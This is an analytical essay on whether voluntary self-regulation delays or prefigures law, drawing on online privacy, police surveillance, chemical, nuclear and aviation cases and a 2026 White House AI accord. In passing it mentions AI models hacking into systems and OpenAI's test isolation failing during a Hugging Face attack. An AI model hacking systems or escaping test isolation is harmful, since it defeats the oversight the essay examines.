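Even honest self-regulation can have drawbacks. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled firms, activists and a regulator over time, and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) adds that the benefits may be smaller than those of public regulation, and depend on genuine effort by firms.

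Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This is evidence that the threat of a law leads firms to restrain themselves, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevents the law. Firms can also have other motives. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, called the sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", but acknowledged that cutting pollution might also cut costs. An AI developer would want to stop thieves from copying its models even without the threat of regulation.

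### Do voluntary rules change people's minds?

For self-regulation to work this way, it has to reduce support for a law among people who would otherwise demand one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) tested this with experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials, covering six environmental issues. The researchers told participants about voluntary programmes that companies had joined and asked whether they supported stricter government rules.

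Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups. The result for activists and officials is more worrying, because they know more about the subject than most voters and have more influence over whether a law passes. But the effect appeared only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that firms may go beyond what the law requires to signal that they are solving a problem themselves. One of his examples is the stock market's "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may help the industry avoid a new tax.

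*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a later attempt to replicate the finding about whole industries, with much weaker results. There was no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points on a 100-point scale, and the result was only marginally significant.

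A study by the same researchers on neonicotinoids, a kind of pesticide, suggests why the overall effect might be small. Participants who learned of companies' efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief that was associated with less support for regulation. But learning of those efforts also changed their beliefs in another way that was associated with more support, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

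The researchers concluded that voluntary efforts probably don't reduce public support for regulation by a meaningful amount. This is more reassuring about voters than about legislators, because a senator who already opposes a law can point to voluntary efforts as a respectable alternative even if public opinion hasn't changed.

### The online privacy law that never came

In the late 1990s, American websites promised to regulate themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured how well they did. In 1998 it surveyed more than 1,400 sites. Among general commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent told visitors anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one that October. The FTC gave the industry more time to regulate itself on adults' data.

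Companies responded by posting privacy policies and joining "seal" programmes, which let a site display a badge if it promised to follow certain rules. Surveys measured how many sites disclosed anything about privacy, and how many covered four basic practices: telling users what the site collects, giving them a choice about how it is used, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure.

| Survey | Any privacy disclosure | All four practices |
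|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 14% | 2% had a comprehensive policy |
| Georgetown University, 1999 | 66% | 10% |
| FTC, 2000 | 88% | 20% |

In July 1999 the FTC told Congress that a law wasn't needed yet. By May 2000 it had voted 3–2 to ask for one. Nearly every site disclosed something by then, but only a fifth covered all four practices even in part, and only 8 percent displayed a seal.

Congress did not pass a general privacy law. George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris. That October, Muris said it was too soon to write workable legislation and that the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing law, with 50 percent more resources for privacy. The FTC could already sue companies that broke their own published privacy policies, because that deceives customers, so a company that promised very little ran much less risk of being sued.

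Self-regulation was only part of the reason the privacy law failed. The FTC openly waited in 1998 and 1999 to see what the industry would do. By 2000 it had judged self-regulation inadequate, but only months remained before the government changed, and the reversal followed the election. The two-year delay turned into more than two decades without a general federal law on online privacy. Backsliding also occurred here, as the World Privacy Forum, a research group, later found that several of the industry's privacy programmes shrank or closed once the pressure had eased.

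In 1998, children's sites were more likely than other sites to disclose their practices (54 percent did), but they were the ones Congress regulated. Lawmakers presumably cared more about children than about which sites had made more effort.

In 2003 California's legislature required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, but let companies decide most of what their policies promised. The legislature took the same approach to AI in SB 53 more than 20 years later.

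### Disclosure or permission?

New York's police have to describe their surveillance technologies but don't need the city council's permission to use them. Oakland, California, requires council approval under an ordinance it adopted in 2018. Before acquiring a new surveillance technology, city staff must write an impact report and a proposed use policy. A commission of residents reviews both documents, and the council then has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including any harm to civil liberties. Residents can sue over violations.

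Police in both Oakland and New York write the first draft of their own rules, but Oakland's council can reject a vague policy or refuse the equipment. If New York had used this system, the NYPD would have needed a council vote before sending out its improved Digidog robots. Instead, the inspector general objected a year after the NYPD had announced them.

How strict an approval law is depends on voters, who can change their minds. San Francisco adopted a similar ordinance in 2019. In March 2024 its voters passed a measure that lets the police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city approves a policy for it.

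The NYPD opposed even the disclosure law for years, so it probably didn't use published policies to avoid an approval law. The disclosure law might still have prevented one by satisfying council members who would otherwise have pushed for more. But it also led to the audits that prompted the council's 2025 laws, although none of those laws gave the council a veto.

Comparing the two cities can't settle the question, because they differed before either law passed. Oakland's ordinance grew out of a public fight in 2013 and 2014 over a planned surveillance centre, which left the city with organised opponents and a privacy commission. In the Maxwell model's terms, campaigning already took fewer resources there.

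### From voluntary commitments to SB 53

The AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. The order still relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to CGTN (2026), and President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, so the companies' commitments outlasted the binding requirement.

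In May 2024, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks. In July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced another signatory to the 2023 commitments, together with government guidelines on preventing misuse.

Meanwhile, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic criticised the original bill but said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

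Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the companies' own policies were good enough. He asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. State Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53, a narrower bill, to cover much of this, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

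| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety rules | Required | Required |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm | Follow the company's own framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut down the model | Required | Not required |

The leading companies already met the requirement that survived. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

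New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. Its governor had amended the bill to resemble SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since passed a law on audits. In Europe, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act also asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework. Lawmakers in all these places borrowed a type of document that Anthropic first published in September 2023.

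### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

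- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

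The voluntary AI accord between Trump and top tech firms creates no legal duties and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

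Defenders mostly presented the accord as a beginning. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying "this is a start". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said innovation and safety do not conflict. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions about governing AI unanswered.

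Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but said afterwards that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

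### What happened in the Senate that day

A Senate objection blocked a mandatory AI safety bill on the day of the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) confirms this.

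Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

But the bill was far from becoming law. Any senator can block a request for unanimous consent, and the bill was so new that it had no number. Cruz's objection ended one attempt to skip the normal process, and Warner promised to keep trying.

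According to Roll Call, Cruz said that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law must also deal with the growing variety of state laws. The accord was not among the reasons Roll Call reports. Cruz was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

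The timing also makes the accord an unlikely cause. Warner made his request before the White House released the text later that day. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported before dawn that negotiations were stuck. Two weeks earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had described the chance of a law before the November elections as nearly gone.

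The accord could still have made it easier for Congress to do nothing. When reporters asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, about legislation, he promised only further deliberation and praised the industry's "statement of principles". Undecided senators had a reason to wait, because they had known for several days that the president would meet the executives. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest share sales in history would really regulate themselves rather than maximise their value.

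Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, still called for new AI regulation at a hearing the next day. He had already argued for mandatory testing of models before release.

### What the companies have done since

The accord had no deadlines for two months. On 3 December, officials from a new White House task force met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

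| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these commitments fairly easily, for instance by asking each company to name its auditor. Others are loose. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes wording that only requires the companies to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

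Trump had also suggested that about ten people would oversee the agreement (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, now appears to fill that role. By early December, the government had created a supervising group and set a timetable, but none of the deadlines had arrived.

### Delay or first draft?

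The online privacy case is the best evidence that self-regulation delays law, because the FTC said it was waiting for the industry. The AI evidence is weaker, because Newsom and Cruz both gave other reasons for blocking a bill, and Trump opposed new AI rules before the accord existed. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord can't have prevented a law that the president would have resisted anyway, though it may have made his position easier to defend.

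The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory either. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described technology executives asking for rules while Trump and Congress held back. Firms in the Maxwell model would never ask for regulation. Some of the executives may sincerely want rules that bind their competitors too. They also risk little by asking for a law that nobody expects to pass, and a federal law might replace stricter state ones.

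The "first draft" view has more direct evidence, since California, New York and Europe all adopted the industry's own kind of document. The six companies and the president also said in their accord that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

Both views can be right about the same law. In the earlier example, if the industry has voluntarily adopted level 5 and the legislature makes it compulsory, the public is protected from backsliding. But it gets level 5 instead of 8, and lawmakers who have just passed an AI law may be reluctant to pass another. SB 53 doesn't secure even level 5, since less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic could still drop its general commitment to pause.

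### What would show cause rather than coincidence?

Comparing industries that regulate themselves with industries that don't would give the wrong answer. Firms write voluntary rules when they fear a law, so the industries with the most voluntary rules will often be those that were closest to being regulated. Many of them will get a law anyway, which could make self-regulation appear to cause legislation even if it delays it. Researchers need a case where voluntary rules changed for a reason unrelated to the threat of a law.

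Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of state legislators about the White House accord, then ask all of them whether they support compulsory audits. Malhotra and colleagues ran a similar experiment with officials on environmental issues. Researchers could also vary the number of signatories they describe, since the effect in the original study depended on nearly complete participation. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the accord's six signatories, so it might reassure legislators less than its supporters hope. The survey would measure only what legislators say they support, which may differ from how they vote.

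Another approach is to compare bills on different subjects. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, which the accord barely covers. That pattern fits the delay theory, but legislatures may also have focused on chatbots because voters use them every day and have no experience with rogue agents. Changes in the pace of each kind of bill after September 2026 would be more useful evidence. If bills on catastrophic risk slowed while chatbot bills continued at their previous pace, and no other event had affected the two differently, the accord would be a likely reason.

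The accord's deadlines offer a smaller test. If several companies miss them, the public has more to gain from a law, and on the Maxwell account senators should hear more demands for one. If support for Warner's bill stays the same whether the companies keep or break their promises, the promises probably weren't holding the bill back.

The Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill could test the "first draft" view, because it was already being written when the companies signed the accord. If the final text included the accord's four layers, that would suggest copying, particularly if earlier drafts had a different structure.

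## What do other industries show about self-reporting with and without outside checks?

The evidence on police departments and AI developers includes few fair comparisons between organisations that face outside checks and similar ones that don't. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries, mostly with data on pollution. A randomised trial in one Indian state also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

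### A chemical industry code without inspectors

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all of its roughly 180 member firms had to adopt.

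The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results firms had to achieve. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* gives the example of a rule that required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". Each firm decided what to cut and by how much, so using less office paper could count. Firms graded their own progress every year, and the grades did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it had never done so.

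Scholars disagreed about whether industry self-regulation could work. Optimists expected executives to shame the laggards at industry meetings and learn from the best performers. Pessimists expected dirty firms to join so that they could hide among the clean ones. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves. Firms therefore have a reason to want a code, but also to leave the work to others.

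King and Lenox tested these predictions in 2000 with data on toxic releases that US plants must report to the government. They found that members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore have truthfully advertised that its pollution had fallen since it joined, even though non-members were reducing theirs faster.

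This comparison has two weaknesses. Plants report their own releases, so members would look worse than they were if the programme made them report more completely. Firms also chose whether to join. If those with the oldest plants were the most eager, they might have improved slowly even without the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join a self-regulation programme. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and used factors such as the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate assumes that the factors used to predict membership don't directly affect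 pollution at the plant being studied, which could be wrong if, for example, one head office runs environmental policy for all of a firm's plants.

The same two economists found that membership reduced serious accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* puts the losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Theories of disclosure similarly suggest trusting an organisation more about dangers to itself.

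Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate among economists about voluntary programmes in general. Some find them quite effective at cutting pollution, and others find them useless or worse.

An AI safety framework resembles the early Responsible Care code. In both, the company sets its own targets, and many of its promises concern procedures, such as running tests or writing reports. But researchers could compare chemical firms that signed the code with those that didn't, because the government collected figures on every plant's releases. No such inventory exists for wrongful arrests or for failures of AI safeguards. Most of the leading AI developers have also published frameworks, so there are few without one to compare them with.

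### What certification added

From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent third party. By then it had also replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme, so it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from certification. Certification mainly confirms that a company has the required management system. The public can't learn from it whether the company pollutes less than its competitors.

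The association is now called the American Chemistry Council, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits, and that since 2017 members have cut their emissions of sulphur oxides by 45 percent and nitrogen oxides by 19 percent. It also reports that emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 percent. The number of facilities reporting those pollutants rose by 14 percent, so the average per facility fell by about 11 percent, though that could mean that the new facilities were small. The council gives no figures for non-members, so readers can't tell whether Responsible Care caused the reductions. A comparison with non-members had reflected badly on the programme in 2000.

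King has since argued that effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and clear, impartial checks on compliance. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he says a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. This is King's own account of his influence, but their unflattering comparison plausibly did more to change the programme than another round of self-assessment would have.

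Studying the effects of certification requires data from many sites. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines accidents at 1,460 facilities owned by 956 firms, before and after the 2005 certification requirement. Researchers could use a similar method to study audits of police departments in the United States, which has thousands of them, if states introduced the audits at different times. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, which is too few for this method.

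### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces or waives penalties for companies that promptly disclose their own violations, correct them and take steps to prevent more. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, counted nearly 3,500 facilities that reported violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had only failed to file paperwork, while others had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or had not installed legally required pollution controls.

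Toffel and Short found in related work that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them. The EPA used the prospect of inspections to encourage self-reporting when it wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections".

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concluded that facilities that reported their violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and perform better environmentally. Regulators responded by shifting inspections and enforcement away from these facilities, and the results suggest this was justified on average.

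That average could mislead, because a facility that is inspected less often will have fewer recorded violations even if its conduct hasn't changed. Toffel and Short reduced this problem by also looking at pollution. The 2008 version of their paper found a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for facilities that already had clean records. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every facility that reported its own violations would therefore make its biggest mistakes with those that had worse records and most needed watching.

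Short and Toffel examined follow-through more closely in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data on US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Organisations were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Frequent inspections seemed to support companies' own efforts. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but couldn't replace ordinary enforcement.

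The study points to a weakness in SB 53. California does not routinely inspect AI developers, so they have less reason to fear that someone else will find a violation first. Anthropic reported its own break-ins in 2026, but it looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. The New York police have even less to gain from reporting their own violations, because the POST Act has no penalty for the city to waive.

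A self-report also covers only what the company chose to look for and disclose. Toffel and Short cite earlier work suggesting that firms kept significant violations out of the EPA programme because they had more to lose than to gain by disclosing them. An AI developer that reports many small incidents may be unusually honest, or it may be leaving out the serious ones. An outsider needs an independent sample of incidents to tell the difference.

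### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside checks comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its High Court created an audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control pollution. Every factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

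The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did this work properly would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them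 only a cursory review.

The researchers worked with the regulator to redesign the system for two years. They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Random selection meant that the two groups should have been similar at the start, so any large difference later was probably due to the reform.

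The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the original visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

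The changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still invented readings. And if plants had still chosen their own auditors instead of having them assigned, auditors would have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks.

### False reports fell by four-fifths

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect them. The researchers could then compare what the auditors reported with what the engineers found soon afterwards at the same chimney or drain.

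| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors under the old rules strongly preferred to report figures between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did.

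Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement, since these firms evidently already knew how to take an honest reading.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of each change separately, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Auditors under the old rules also became more accurate after engineers rechecked one of their plants, which suggests the risk of getting caught mattered on its own.

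### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants. They varied so much here that, for one common measure of water pollution, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations was nearly as large as the legal limit.

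Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

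The average also depends heavily on a few plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against the cap because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they called these numbers "far from definitive". The trial lasted only two years, and they warned that auditors might eventually collude with the engineers who checked them. About 30 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, so better audits couldn't directly reveal much about them.

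### Applying the Gujarat reform to police and AI

The lesson that best applies to AI is that an outsider's independence depends on who can hire and replace them. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each AI company hires its own external auditor, as the Gujarat plants did. Refusing payment, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, doesn't fully remove the problem, because a harsh evaluator risks not being invited to the next investigation.

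Repeat checks would be fairly easy to arrange for some AI tests because a developer can keep a copy of a model unchanged, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second evaluator could then rerun a random sample of the tests. Police auditors could also recheck a random sample of facial recognition searches if the department had kept the records.

Other parts of the reform would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had legal limits on each pollutant, standard instruments for measuring it and dozens of audit firms to assign at random. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how well a model may perform at hacking, and few organisations have the expertise to test the strongest models. Randomly assigning three qualified evaluators among six companies would still stop the companies from choosing lenient ones, but it would produce too few cases to show statistically that the arrangement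 worked.

The pollution results also depended on a regulator with real power. Accurate reports about New York's police would go to an inspector general who can publish findings but can't shut down a programme. The Gujarat trial gives little reason to expect that accuracy alone would change what a department does.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Self-regulation has been much stricter in nuclear power than it was under Responsible Care. US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends its own staff and experienced people from other companies to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It rates every plant, and chief executives learn their competitors' ratings at private meetings. The industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when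 it sets premiums, so a company with a bad rating pays more.

INPO also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal regulator that can close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after an inspection. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little response, but the NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

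Safety improved greatly in the following decades. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every US nuclear operator joined, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO and the NRC together still didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid leaking for years had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. They found the damage during an inspection that the NRC had demanded.

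Police departments seem better suited to this kind of peer inspection than AI developers. Departments don't compete for customers, so a drone commander from Chicago could inspect New York's programme without learning anything that would hurt the NYPD commercially. The utilities that founded INPO were mostly local monopolies, so they didn't compete for customers either. But an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see secrets worth billions of dollars.

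AI developers share the nuclear industry's strongest motive for self-regulation, because an accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But neither AI developers nor the police have an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has permanent inspectors and the power to stop operations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, keeps its plant reports confidential. That may encourage plants to be candid with INPO's inspectors, but it works only because the NRC can see the reports, and it gives the public almost nothing to check.

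### Boeing's approval of its own aircraft

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator can have full legal authority and still depend on the company's description of its product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it, but it has long delegated much of the technical work to the manufacturer's employees. They approve designs on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays and manages them. The FAA delegates this work because the manufacturer has far more engineers who understand the product than the agency could hire, and the same reason applies to AI.

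The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS originally operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, so one faulty reading could set it off.

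Some Boeing employees told FAA engineers about the expansion. But the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not hear about it, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilot manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after its flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly forced its nose down. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

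A congressional investigation later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 that helps explain why delegation failed. Of the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure. Like the Gujarat auditors, they were paid by the organisation they were supposed to check. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for this work, but the manufacturers still pay them.

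Delegated certification is stricter than anything AI developers face in the United States, where no federal agency has to approve a model before release. The Boeing case is still relevant to how developers describe their safeguards. Boeing gave different parts of the FAA different accounts of the same software, and a late change made the reassuring account out of date. OpenAI's description of its tests as isolated was similarly out of date by July 2026, because some of its staff had already seen the isolation fail.

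Finding out what had gone wrong was much easier in aviation, because aircraft carry flight recorders and governments have independent investigators with the legal power to examine them. The public knew within weeks of the first crash that the software had pushed the nose down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself held most of the equivalent evidence.

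## Which forms of verification can make a self-description believable?

Auditors in Gujarat reported far more accurately after a reform stopped the plants they checked from choosing and paying them. One of the first questions about any form of verification is therefore who hires the checker. It also matters what the checker can see and publish, and what happens after it finds a problem. Forms of verification also differ in which failures they can detect, since a policy can be vague or incomplete, and the organisation can break it or rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

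| Form | Who selects and pays the checker | What the checker can see | What the checker can publish | After a bad finding | Failures it detects best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Usually the organisation | Records the organisation agrees to share | Often only a summary | The organisation decides what to do | Broken rules, vague rules |
| Embedded assessment | The organisation selects; some evaluators refuse payment | Internal systems, staff and documents | A report, after redactions | Executives or the board decide | Broken rules, omissions |
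| European Commission inspection | The Commission | Documents and the model itself | Decisions, without trade secrets | Fines or limits on sales | Breaches of the law, omissions |
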